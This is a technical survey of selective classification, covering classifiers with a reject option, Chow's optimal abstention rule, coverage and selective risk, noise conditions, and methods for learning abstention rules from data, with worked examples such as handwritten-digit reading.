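# Selective classification: abstaining near decision boundaries and where labels are unreliable

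## Classifiers that may decline to answer: setting and terms

In machine learning, selective classification is the study of classifiers that can abstain, meaning that they give no label for some inputs. Abstaining on doubtful inputs lowers the error rate on the rest, but a person or a slower procedure must then handle the inputs the classifier leaves unlabeled. Many papers call this classification "with a reject option" and use "reject" to mean "abstain".

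The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer comes from machines that read characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow gave the machine one channel for each character and an extra "rejection channel", and looked for the design with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Engineers soon reported both rates together. For example, Casey and Nagy (1966) reported 1% errors with 7% rejects for their reader of printed Chinese.

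Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, describe a later system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that read hand-printed digits, which they ran on 2,100 filled-in forms. A neural network produced ten output values, one per digit, and the system chose the digit with the largest value. If that value fell below a threshold, the system passed the handwritten digit to a person to key in. Some digits were ambiguous to people too, such as a 3 that human readers also took for an 8.

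The system classified 94.1% of digits correctly with no abstentions. Abstaining on 10% raised accuracy on the rest to 97.8%, and abstaining on 20% raised it to 98.7%. Further abstention helped little, and accuracy was only 99.2% at 50%. By these numbers, the machine had misread about 40% of the first tenth sent for keying, but only about 9% of the second tenth. Most of the clerk's work therefore went into digits that the machine had read correctly. Garris and Wilson also trained a second network to spot misreadings from all ten outputs. They expected it to beat the plain threshold, but it did slightly worse.

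### Classifier, coverage and selective risk

A learner receives a training sample of m labelled examples, each drawn independently from the same unknown distribution of inputs X and labels Y. With two classes, the label is 0 or 1. The learner chooses one classifier f from a hypothesis class F, such as all straight-line boundaries in a plane. The VC dimension V measures how flexible F is. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that the classifiers in F can label them in every possible way. Straight lines can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so V = 3 for this class.

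The label probability η(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given the input x. The Bayes classifier answers 1 where η(x) exceeds 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, recall that no classifier has a lower probability of error. Even so, where η(x) = 0.9, it answers 1 and is wrong one time in ten.

In handwriting, η has a concrete meaning, because different people may intend different digits by the same shape. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, define an ideal reader as one that names the most probable character and gives the probability, over writers and readers, that this answer is right. To check roughly how close the machines of the day came to this ideal, Geist classified 10,000 digits by eye. He set aside 1.2% as ambiguous and misclassified 0.35% of the rest. At the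 same abstention rate, the best machine in their comparison made more than four times as many errors.

The standard definitions for abstention come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), in which f is an ordinary classifier and g is a selection function. Where g(x) = 1 the output is f(x), and where g(x) = 0 the classifier abstains. (Their general version also allows g to take values in between, as probabilities of answering.) Two numbers describe the pair:

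- coverage, φ = P(g(X) = 1), the probability of an answer;
- selective risk, r = P(f(X) ≠ Y and g(X) = 1) / φ, the error rate among the answers.

Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, the classifier accepts 800, and 16 of those 800 answers are wrong. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 16/800, or 2%. Dividing the 16 errors by all 1,000 inputs would give 1.6%, a different quantity. Selective risk also doesn't depend on what f would have answered for the other 200 inputs. If 156 of those answers would have been right, abstaining avoided 44 errors but lost 156 correct labels.

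In practice, g usually combines a confidence score, which the model assigns to each input, with a threshold that the score must reach. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, note that designers mostly set the threshold on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training, because scores on the training data can be misleading. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives the risk-coverage curve. This curve depends only on the order in which the score ranks the inputs, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. If the 1992 digit reader had ranked every error last, it could have reached zero errors by abstaining on 6% of its classifications, whereas its actual error rate at that point was 3.1%.

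A designer can cap the selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest risk. A third option is to assign a loss of c to each abstention and 1 to each error, then minimize the expected loss. Chow's rule solves this last problem optimally when the label probabilities are known. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) still uses the same pair of functions and the same curve, applied to language models.

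### Three reasons to abstain

An answer can be doubtful because the label is random, because the learner has too little data, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Collecting more data of the same kind reliably reduces only the doubt caused by too little data.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the first with a coin toss and the second with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, whereas they can't find out beforehand how the coin will land.

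In classification, randomness appears where the two classes overlap, so that identical inputs have different labels. More examples give a better estimate of η(x) there, but they do not move η(x) itself away from 1/2, though measuring a new feature might. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. The second feature also makes the model harder to fit and increases the data needed, so part of the randomness has turned into lack of knowledge. Which randomness is irreducible therefore depends on which features the designer has chosen to record.

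The classifiers in F that fit the training sample without error form the version space. Where they disagree on a label, the sample does not contain enough data to determine it. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, instead measure the lack of data by the expected gap in loss between the learned predictor and the Bayes predictor. Their predictor abstains when this gap exceeds a set threshold.

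Their running example, which predicts a number instead of a class, shows that the two reasons for abstaining can lead to nearly opposite decisions. Inputs cluster around x = 0, and the variance of the label is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², so the labels are least noisy near x = −8. With a penalty of 1 for each abstention, a rule based on the true distribution answers only where the variance is at most 1, from about x = −12.7 to −3.3. Fewer than one input in a thousand falls in that range. With ten training examples, a rule based on the gap to the Bayes predictor answers close to the training inputs, however noisy their labels, and abstains far from them.

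Declining to answer on inputs unlike the training data is usually called novelty rejection, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from ambiguity rejection. Such inputs can come from a broken sensor or a change in the population. Ruggieri and Pugnana classify them as a lack of knowledge, which is right in the sense that examples from the new region would help, but a larger sample from the old source may contain no such examples.

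A badly chosen hypothesis class also causes errors that more data will not remove. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that if the true boundary is a curve and F contains only straight lines, even the best line will be wrong in some places, however many examples the learner has. A richer class can remove those errors, though it often needs more data.

Telling the reasons apart on a given input is harder than defining them. *CHASE* (2026) notes that a single confidence score does not identify the source of the doubt. Computing separate scores may not solve this. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) cites benchmark results in which learned estimates of uncertainty from randomness and uncertainty from lack of knowledge had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. Estimates this strongly correlated are poor evidence for deciding whether to collect more data or call in a human.

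### Noise margin, geometric margin and score gap

Writers on abstention use the word "margin" for three quantities. The noise margin, |2η(x) − 1|, is a property of the data. It is 0 where both labels are equally likely and 1 where the label is certain. The geometric margin is the distance from an input to a classifier's decision boundary. The score gap is the difference between a model's two highest scores. With two classes, the score gap equals the noise margin if the scores are the true label probabilities. Otherwise, the two may be only weakly related.

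The common picture of abstention uses the geometric margin. *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* (2013) describes a classifier that abstains in the band between two parallel surfaces, one on each side of the boundary. This works well when η moves steadily away from 1/2 on both sides of the boundary, which is not guaranteed.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and let η(x) be 0.05 below 5, 0.95 from 5 to 8, and 0.55 from 8 upwards. The Bayes classifier has a single boundary, at 5. Suppose a learned linear model has the same boundary and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5))). As is usual for such models, its confidence in the predicted label rises with distance from the boundary.

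| Input | η(x) | Noise margin | Geometric margin | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| x = 9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.999 |

The input at 9 is far from the boundary and has a nearly perfect score, yet the model's answer there is wrong 45% of the time. In this case, abstaining near the boundary raises the error rate among the inputs the model answers. With full coverage, the model errs on 13% of inputs. If it answers only at a distance of 3 or more, coverage drops to 40% and selective risk rises to 25%, because the model abstains on inputs with clean labels and still answers the ones with noisy labels.

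### Massart noise and Tsybakov noise

How well a learner can do depends on how often the noise margin is small, which theorists describe with two standard conditions. Under Massart noise with bound ν < 1/2, the label differs from the Bayes classifier's with a probability that may vary from input to input but never exceeds ν. The noise margin |2η(x) − 1| is therefore at least 1 − 2ν everywhere.

The example above satisfies the condition with ν = 0.45. The flip rate is 5% on most inputs and 45% on inputs of 8 or more, so the noise margin never drops below 0.1. The bound describes only the worst input, and the average flip rate is 13%. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) places the model between uniform random flips, where every label has the same flip rate, and noise that an adversary controls completely. Varying rates are realistic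 because some inputs are harder or more ambiguous to label than others.

The Tsybakov noise condition drops the fixed floor. It lets label probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1/2, provided that few inputs are involved: for some constant C and exponent α,

P(|2η(X) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) calls this kind of condition a "margin" or "low noise" assumption, where "margin" means the noise margin. A larger α means fewer nearly random labels. At α = 0 the condition excludes nothing, because a probability never exceeds 1. As α tends to infinity, the condition becomes Massart's condition (*K-NN active learning under local smoothness assumption*, 2020).

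An example adapted from *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) has inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η(x) = 1/2 + 0.4·x^β, so the noise margin is 0.8·x^β. With β = 1, one input in ten has a noise margin of 0.08 or less, and halving that limit halves the share, so α = 1. With β = 2, the label probability stays near 1/2 over a wider range of inputs, so 32% of inputs have a noise margin of 0.08 or less, and α = 1/2. Neither case satisfies Massart's condition for any ν below 1/2, because η(x) approaches 1/2 as x approaches 0. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 for every input, so there is no decision boundary between the classes, even though labels near x = 0 are almost random.

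The notation for the exponent varies between papers. *Beyond Tsybakov* writes it as α/(1 − α), with α between 0 and 1, so its α = 1/2 corresponds to α = 1 in the inequality above.

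## The best rule when label probabilities are known

Suppose the designer knows η(x) exactly for every input, so that lack of data causes no doubt. An error costs 1, an abstention costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. At each input there are three expected costs to compare:

- answering 1 costs 1 − η(x), the probability that the label is 0;
- answering 0 costs η(x);
- abstaining costs c.

The Bayes classifier gives the more probable label, so its expected loss at x is min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Abstaining has a loss of c, which is smaller when min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) exceeds c and the same when they are equal. Chow's rule therefore abstains exactly when c ≤ η(x) ≤ 1 − c and otherwise gives the more probable label. The expected loss over all inputs, called the Chow risk, is the probability of a wrong answer plus c times the probability of abstaining. Chow's rule minimizes this risk because it chooses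 the option with the smallest expected loss at every input, and the decision at one input does not restrict the decision at another.

With two classes, the penalty c for abstaining must be below 1/2 for the rule to be useful, since a coin flip is wrong only half the time. When the costs are in money, c is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an undetected error. If keying a digit by hand costs 2 cents and an undetected error costs 20 cents, then c = 0.1.

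With c = 0.2, the rule answers 1 where η(x) is above 0.8 and 0 where it is below 0.2. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule gives the same answer whether η(x) is 0.88 or 0.96. A learner only needs to know which side of each threshold η(x) falls on, which can be easier than estimating η(x) itself.

In terms of the noise margin, the rule abstains where |2η(x) − 1| ≤ 1 − 2c. It does not use the geometric margin. In the earlier example with inputs from 0 to 10, an abstention penalty of c = 0.2 means abstaining on every input from 8 upwards, although those inputs are the farthest from the boundary on their side. This gives 80% coverage and 5% selective risk, compared with 40% coverage and 25% selective risk when answering only at a distance of 3 or more from the boundary.

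Chow published the rule in papers of 1957 and 1970, both of which appear in the reprint volume *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The 1970 paper includes a case in which abstaining near the boundary is exactly right. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ > μ₂. The boundary is halfway between the means, and Chow's rule abstains within a distance of

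σ² / (μ₁ − μ₂) · ln(1/c − 1)

on either side. Take means that are two standard deviations apart. Without abstention, the error rate is 15.9%. At c = 0.3 the band reaches 0.42 standard deviations each way, coverage is 80%, and selective risk is 9.7%. At c = 0.1 the band reaches 1.10 standard deviations and so takes in both class means, where the more probable label is right only 88% of the time. Coverage drops to 48% and selective risk to 3.7%.

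With more than two classes, let η_k(x) be the probability of class k for input x. The best answer is the most probable class, which is wrong with probability 1 − max η_k(x), so the rule abstains when max η_k(x) ≤ 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this form with an abstention penalty c(x) that may vary by input, which would suit documents that take a clerk different amounts of time.

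Whether the rule abstains depends only on the largest class probability. With three classes, the best answer is wrong half the time whether the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The rule therefore makes the same decision in both cases, even though the gap between the top two probabilities differs. The largest of n probabilities is at least 1/n, so the rule never abstains when the penalty for abstaining is above 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten digits.

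### What further abstention achieves

Suppose η(X) is uniform on [0, 1]. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers when η(x) is below c or above 1 − c. Each of these intervals has width c, so coverage is 2c. Within each interval, the probability of a wrong answer is uniform on [0, c], so selective risk is the average, c/2. The error mass, the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer, is 2c · c/2 = c².

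| Price c | Coverage | Error mass | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The threshold c is the highest chance of error the rule allows on any single input. Selective risk, the resulting error rate, is an average over all accepted inputs. Chow showed that it never exceeds c, and here it is half of c.

Lowering the abstention penalty c from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the abstention rate from 0 to 20% and cuts the error mass from 25% to 16%. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 also adds 20 percentage points of abstention, but cuts the error mass only from 4% to 1%. The abstention rate is a = 1 − 2c, and the error mass is c² = (1 − a)²/4. The derivative of the error mass with respect to a is −(1 − a)/2 = −c, so a small further increase in abstention removes c times that amount of error.

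Chow's 1970 paper proves that this holds for any distribution. When the price falls slightly, from c to c − Δ, the rule newly abstains on inputs where its answer was wrong with a probability between c − Δ and c. If these inputs make up a share s of the total, the error mass falls by between (c − Δ)s and c·s. As Δ shrinks, the reduction per unit of abstention tends to c. (Where many inputs have the same chance of error, the abstention rate jumps instead of moving smoothly, but the reduction per unit is still c.)

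Abstaining more often brings diminishing returns because the rule abstains first on the inputs where it is most often wrong. Each later group of inputs contains fewer errors and more right answers. With two classes, even the first group contains at least as many right answers as wrong ones, because the Bayes classifier is never wrong more than half the time. The 1992 digit reader followed the same pattern, although it was not an optimal rule. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) applies Chow's relation to telling two states apart by measurement, where the first abstentions also remove the most error.

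The slope also makes it possible to work out the error rate without any labels. Let R(t) be the abstention rate at price t. The error mass at price c is then

E(c) = −∫₀ᶜ t dR(t).

In the uniform example R(t) = 1 − 2t, and the integral gives c² as before. Chow saw this as a practical way to estimate a reading machine's errors, which usually take human inspection to find, because the machine can count its own abstentions at a series of thresholds. The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, however. If a model reports a probability of 0.99 for answers that are right 90% of the time, the integral will understate the errors. Chow therefore also suggested testing a model's assumptions by comparing the trade-off curve it predicts with the one observed on labelled data.

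### A price, a cap or a floor

The penalty for abstaining can be hard to set. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) gives medical diagnosis as an example. A designer can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. The first option suits a contract that promises a certain accuracy, and the second suits a clinic whose doctors can review at most 30% of the scans.

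Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that all three problems have solutions of the same form. The classifier is the Bayes classifier. The selection function accepts an input x if the classifier's expected loss at x is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. It accepts inputs exactly at the threshold with some fixed probability. The result covers any number of classes and any table of losses. Chow had already proved part of this in 1957, showing that a rule of this kind has the lowest error rate for a given abstention rate when all errors count equally.

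An exchange argument shows why the goals lead to the same kind of rule. Suppose a rule accepts some inputs with a 20% chance of error and abstains on an equally large group with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the selective risk. A rule that permits such a swap can't be the best for its coverage, so the best rule must accept inputs in order of increasing risk, which leaves only the cut-off to choose.

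In the uniform example, an abstention penalty of 0.1, a 5% cap on selective risk and a 20% floor on coverage all lead to the same rule, which is to abstain when the chance of error exceeds 10%. This threshold is twice the cap because the cap limits the average chance of error over all answered inputs, and safer answers offset riskier ones. A designer who mistakes the cap for a limit on each input will abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%, which lowers selective risk to 2.5% but halves coverage.

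*Know When to Abstain* (2025) reaches the same ordering by treating each decision to accept as a hypothesis test of whether the classifier's answer is right. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful test between two hypotheses, the best score is the density of x among correctly classified inputs divided by its density among misclassified ones. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio rises as the chance of error at x falls, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the chance of error does, from least to most likely to be wrong. Franc and colleagues show that for any fixed classifier, not only the Bayes classifier, the best selection function ranks inputs by that classifier's own expected loss.

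Inputs tied at the threshold need separate treatment. In an example from Chow's 1970 paper, two classes are equally common, and inputs are uniform on [0, 1] for the first and [0.5, 2.5] for the second. The classes overlap between 0.5 and 1, where every input belongs to the second class with probability 1/3. These tied inputs make up 3/8 of the total. Answering all of them gives full coverage and an error rate of 12.5%, while abstaining on all of them gives 62.5% coverage and no errors.

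When the abstention penalty is exactly 1/3, answering the tied inputs, abstaining on them, and any mixture of the two all have the same Chow risk, so the choice is arbitrary. Under a 5% cap the choice matters, because answering every tied input breaks the cap and abstaining on all of them gives up coverage needlessly. The best rule accepts about 29% of them, which brings coverage to 73.5%. Here the designer could pick that 29% at random or, since all the tied inputs are equally risky, answer every input up to 0.647 and abstain from there to 1. But if the ties come from a single repeated input, such as identical answers on a form, any fixed rule must treat them all alike, and only a random choice can accept just some of them. With continuous measurements, ties are usually so rare that Franc and Prusa call their effect negligible in practice.

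### When some errors cost more than others

Chow's 1957 paper allowed a different cost for each kind of error, on the ground that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The optimal machine computes the expected cost of every possible answer and of abstaining, then picks the smallest. With two classes, let a wrong 1 cost A and a wrong 0 cost B. Answering 1 costs A(1 − η(x)) and answering 0 costs B·η(x), so the rule becomes:

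- answer 1 if η(x) > 1 − c/A;
- answer 0 if η(x) < c/B;
- abstain in between.

In a screening test, for example, the loss might be 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for an abstention. The best rule is then to declare a patient healthy only if the probability of disease is below 2%, and ill only if it is above 80%. Without the option to abstain, the answer with the lower expected loss would change from healthy to ill at 9%. The range for abstaining extends 7 percentage points below this boundary and 71 above it, so a band of equal width on each side would be a poor approximation.

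Abstention can be optimal only if c/A + c/B is at most 1. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives the corresponding condition for a general table of costs. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that two separate thresholds also arise when the designer limits the selective error of each class.

When correct answers bring a benefit, abstaining forfeits it, so the condition for abstaining may fail even if the penalty for abstaining seems small. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) tested seven combinations of benefits and penalties on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes, and in four of them abstaining never helped. In one of the four, a correct diagnosis gained 50 for a diabetic patient and 25 for a healthy one, while a missed case lost 50, a false alarm lost 25, and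 an abstention lost 12.5. If η is the probability of diabetes, answering "diabetes" is worth 75η − 25 on average and answering "healthy" is worth 25 − 75η. One of the two is always worth at least 0, so answering is always better than abstaining and losing 12.5.

Doubling both error costs changes the values to 100η − 50 and 25 − 125η. Both are below −12.5, the value of abstaining, when η is between 0.3 and 0.375, so abstaining is best in that range. Tortorella chose the two thresholds from the true and false positive rates at each score, without assuming that the network's scores were true probabilities. With the doubled error costs, the option to abstain raised the average value per patient from 9.2 to 16.1. The test set had fewer than 154 patients, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

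### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal when the true label probabilities are known, but a working system has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that even a carefully chosen single threshold can fail when the probabilities are estimated. The paper illustrates this with two overlapping classes, where the estimates are too high on one side of the boundary and too low on the other.

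Suppose abstaining counts as 0.2 of an error, so the rule should accept answers with at least an 80% chance of being right. Some inputs that the model labels 1 have a reported probability of 0.85, but the model is right on only 75% of them. Some inputs that it labels 0 have a reported probability of 0.75, but it is right on 85% of them. The rule should abstain on the first group and accept the second. No single threshold on the reported probability does this, because any threshold low enough to accept 0.75 also accepts 0.85.

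To remedy this, Fumera and colleagues propose one threshold per class. The system finds the class with the highest estimated probability and abstains if that probability is below the class's threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 for label 1 and 0.7 for label 0 leads to the right decision for both groups. The researchers report a proof that, for any abstention rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as the single threshold. This must be true, since the class thresholds can all be set to the same value. How much class thresholds improve accuracy depends on the errors in the probability estimates.

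To find the thresholds, Fumera and colleagues start from values so low that the system never abstains. At each step, their algorithm tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional abstention. It stops when no change improves accuracy without exceeding the permitted abstention rate. The search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

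Fumera and colleagues tested the method on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using pixels from five kinds of field. Each pixel combined brightness values from six optical bands and nine radar channels. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network on 5,124 pixels and tested them on another 5,820. For both classifiers, a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at abstention rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels, and five thresholds can fit a given sample more closely than one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much of the advantage would carry over to new pixels.

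Class thresholds work when the estimates rank inputs correctly within each predicted class, but they can't fix a wrong ranking. If two inputs with the same predicted label are in the wrong order, no threshold for that label can accept the safer one and abstain on the riskier one. Hendrickx and colleagues describe thresholds that vary by region of the input space. These can help when the quality of the scores differs between regions, but setting each extra threshold takes more data and computation. They also describe calibrating the scores instead, so that a given value means the same thing everywhere and a single threshold is enough.

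## Learning the rule from data

Chow's rule requires the label probability η(x), but a learner has only labelled examples. It can estimate η and use the estimate in Chow's rule as if it were exact. It can also skip the probabilities and train a score whose size determines when to abstain, or train a separate function to make that decision. The usual measure of a learned rule is its excess Chow risk, which is its Chow risk minus that of Chow's rule with the true probabilities.

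### Plugging in an estimate of η

A plug-in rule puts an estimate η̂(x) where Chow's rule has η(x) and keeps the same thresholds, c and 1 − c.

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, describe an earlier result by Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) on how fast such a rule approaches the optimum. The speed depends on how well η̂ estimates η and on how often η(X) falls near c or 1 − c. A simple bound shows both effects. For every t > 0, the excess Chow risk is at most

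P(|η̂(X) − η(X)| > t) + t · [P(|η(X) − c| ≤ t) + P(|η(X) − (1 − c)| ≤ t)].

The first term is the estimation error. Where the estimate is off by more than t, the rule may choose badly, which adds at most 1 to the expected loss. The second term covers inputs where the estimate is within t of the truth. There the plug-in rule can differ from Chow's rule only if η(x) is within t of a threshold, and the mistake then adds little to the expected loss. For example, with c = 0.2, η(x) = 0.79 and η̂(x) = 0.81, the rule answers with an expected loss of 0.21, while abstaining would have given a loss of 0.20.

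The bound does not involve label probabilities near 1/2. An ordinary classifier has its threshold at 1/2, so a small estimation error can change its answer on inputs with these probabilities. With c = 0.2, the plug-in rule abstains on these inputs, and only an estimation error of about 0.3 would change that.

The Tsybakov noise condition carries over to the new thresholds in the same way, now requiring P(|η(X) − c| ≤ t) and P(|η(X) − (1 − c)| ≤ t) to both be at most K·t^α for some constant K. Suppose 30% of inputs have coin-flip labels, and η(x) is 0.05 or 0.95 for the rest. The original condition fails for every α above 0 because 30% of the inputs are exactly at 1/2. With c = 0.2, no input is within 0.1 of either threshold, so the new condition holds for every α. With c = 0.05, it fails for every α above 0 because the other 70% of inputs are exactly at the thresholds. How hard the rule is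 to learn therefore depends on c as well as on the data.

Let n be the number of labelled examples, and suppose the typical error of the estimator η̂ shrinks like n^(−γ/2), with much larger errors exponentially rare. If t is slightly above the typical error, the first term of the bound is negligible and the second is about t · t^α, where α describes the data. The excess Chow risk then falls like n^(−(1+α)γ/2), up to logarithmic factors.

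A rule in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) shows most clearly what determines γ. The rule divides the input space, a cube with one dimension for each of D features, into small cubes and estimates η in each as the average label there. Larger cubes reduce noise because they average over more labels, but they also hide changes in η within each cube. If η differs between any two points by at most a constant times their distance to the power β, the cube size that best balances these effects gives γ = 2β/(2β + D).

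With β = 1 and α = 1, the excess Chow risk falls as n^(−2/3) with one feature and as n^(−1/6) with ten. Halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data with one feature and 64 times as much with ten. A parametric model such as logistic regression can learn faster, but only if its assumed form is roughly right.

Shekhar and colleagues designed their rule for a cap on the abstention rate rather than a penalty per abstention. The threshold is then unknown too, but the learner can find it without labels by applying η̂ to unlabelled inputs and counting how many fall in each candidate band around 1/2. To keep the true abstention rate under the cap with high probability, it sets its target below the cap by a margin of √(72 ln(4m)/m), where m is the number of unlabelled inputs. This guarantee is much too cautious for samples of 10,000, where the margin is about 28 percentage points and a cap of 30%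 would leave the rule abstaining on little more than 2% of inputs.

The number of cubes also grows exponentially with the number of features. For practical use, Shekhar and colleagues propose searching over penalties for abstaining. The learner trains a classifier with a penalty between 0 and 1/2 and measures its abstention rate on the unlabelled inputs. It then raises the penalty if the rate is too high, or lowers it if the rate is too low, and trains again. On the Pima diabetes data, this search produced abstention rates very close to caps between 10% and 60%.

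### Training a score directly

Chow's rule doesn't need η(x) itself, so a learner could try to minimize the Chow risk on the training data without estimating probabilities. This is computationally hard because the loss jumps between 0, c and 1. Learners therefore minimize a convex substitute, called a surrogate loss.

Bartlett and Wegkamp adapted the hinge loss of support vector machines for this purpose. They write the two labels as y = −1 and y = 1 and learn a real-valued score h(x). The sign of the score is the answer, and the classifier abstains where |h(x)| is at most some threshold k. With z = y·h(x), which is positive when the sign is right, the loss is

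- 0 if z ≥ 1;
- 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1;
- 1 − az if z < 0, where a = (1 − c)/c.

At c = 1/2 the slope a is 1, which gives the ordinary hinge loss. A lower penalty c for abstaining makes the slope for wrong answers steeper, so confident wrong scores are penalized more. The slope is 4 at c = 0.2 and 9 at c = 0.1.

The steeper slope pushes doubtful scores to zero. For a score h between 0 and 1, the expected loss at x is

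η(1 − h) + (1 − η)(1 + ah) = 1 + h·[a(1 − η) − η].

With c = 0.2, the bracket is 4 − 5η, which is negative exactly when η is above 0.8. Raising the score to 1 then lowers the expected loss. Raising it further doesn't help, because the loss on right answers is already 0 and the loss on wrong ones keeps growing. By symmetry, the best score is −1 when η is below 0.2. When η is between 0.2 and 0.8, any move away from 0 raises the expected loss. The best score is therefore 1, 0 or −1 exactly where Chow's rule answers 1, abstains or answers −1.

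A surrogate loss is calibrated if minimizing its expected value at each input leads to the same decision as minimizing the original loss. Because a trained score only approximates the exact minimizer, Bartlett and Wegkamp also prove that the excess Chow risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. If c is the loss for abstaining, the constant is c/k for thresholds k up to 1/2, and 1 for thresholds between 1/2 and 1 − c. The best choice is k = 1/2, which gives a constant of 2c. When c = 0.2, the constant is 0.4 at k = 1/2 and 2 at k = 0.1.

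A standard convex solver can find the score that minimizes this loss on the training data, even with kernels, which let a support vector machine draw curved boundaries. How fast the excess surrogate risk falls with more data again depends on how many inputs have η near c or 1 − c. For the simplest classes of score, it falls like n^(−1/2) when α = 0, and the rate approaches n^(−1) as α grows. The bound also includes twice the excess surrogate risk of the best score in the class, which more data does not reduce.

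The ideal score takes only three values, so η can't be recovered from it. A clinic that lowers its penalty for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore has to retrain the classifier, whereas a plug-in rule only needs new thresholds. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) takes an intermediate approach, using a loss that concentrates on estimating η near the two thresholds.

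In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee and colleagues split the problem into two ordinary classification tasks so that they don't have to estimate η. One classifier predicts whether η(x) is above 1 − c, and the other predicts whether it is above c. The system answers 1 if the first prediction is yes, answers 0 if the second is no, and abstains otherwise.

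The costs assigned to false positives and false negatives set each classifier's threshold. If a false positive costs 0.8 and a false negative costs 0.2, the expected cost is 0.8(1 − η) for answering 1 and 0.2η for answering 0, so answering 1 is better exactly when η is above 0.8. Swapping the costs moves the threshold to 0.2. With more than two classes, the system needs one such classifier per class to test whether that class's probability is above 1 − c, and it abstains if every test is negative. When c is below 1/2, at most one of the ideal classifiers can give a positive result, but more than one learned classifier may do so.

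The practical benefit is a wider choice of losses, since any loss calibrated for ordinary classification works. These include the sigmoid and ramp losses, which are unsuitable for a plug-in rule because they cannot recover η. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found in experiments that such losses can help when some training labels are wrong. They also argue that probability estimates are unreliable when the model has the wrong form or is very flexible, as neural networks are.

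### Learning a separate abstention function

With Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss, one score has to settle both the answer and whether to give it. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, separate the two decisions. Their learner picks a score h from one class of functions and an abstention function s from another, and it abstains where s(x) ≤ 0. The loss on one example is

L = 1[y·h(x) ≤ 0] · 1[s(x) > 0] + c · 1[s(x) ≤ 0],

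where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The expected value of L is the Chow risk. A threshold on the score is the special case s(x) = |h(x)| − k.

If the learner could use any function, the special case would be enough, because h(x) = η(x) − 1/2 with k = 1/2 − c gives Chow's rule. The restriction hurts when the learner must choose from a limited class of functions. Cortes and colleagues show this with a single feature and a linear score, where the inputs the classifier should abstain on lie at one end of the line and the decision boundary lies elsewhere.

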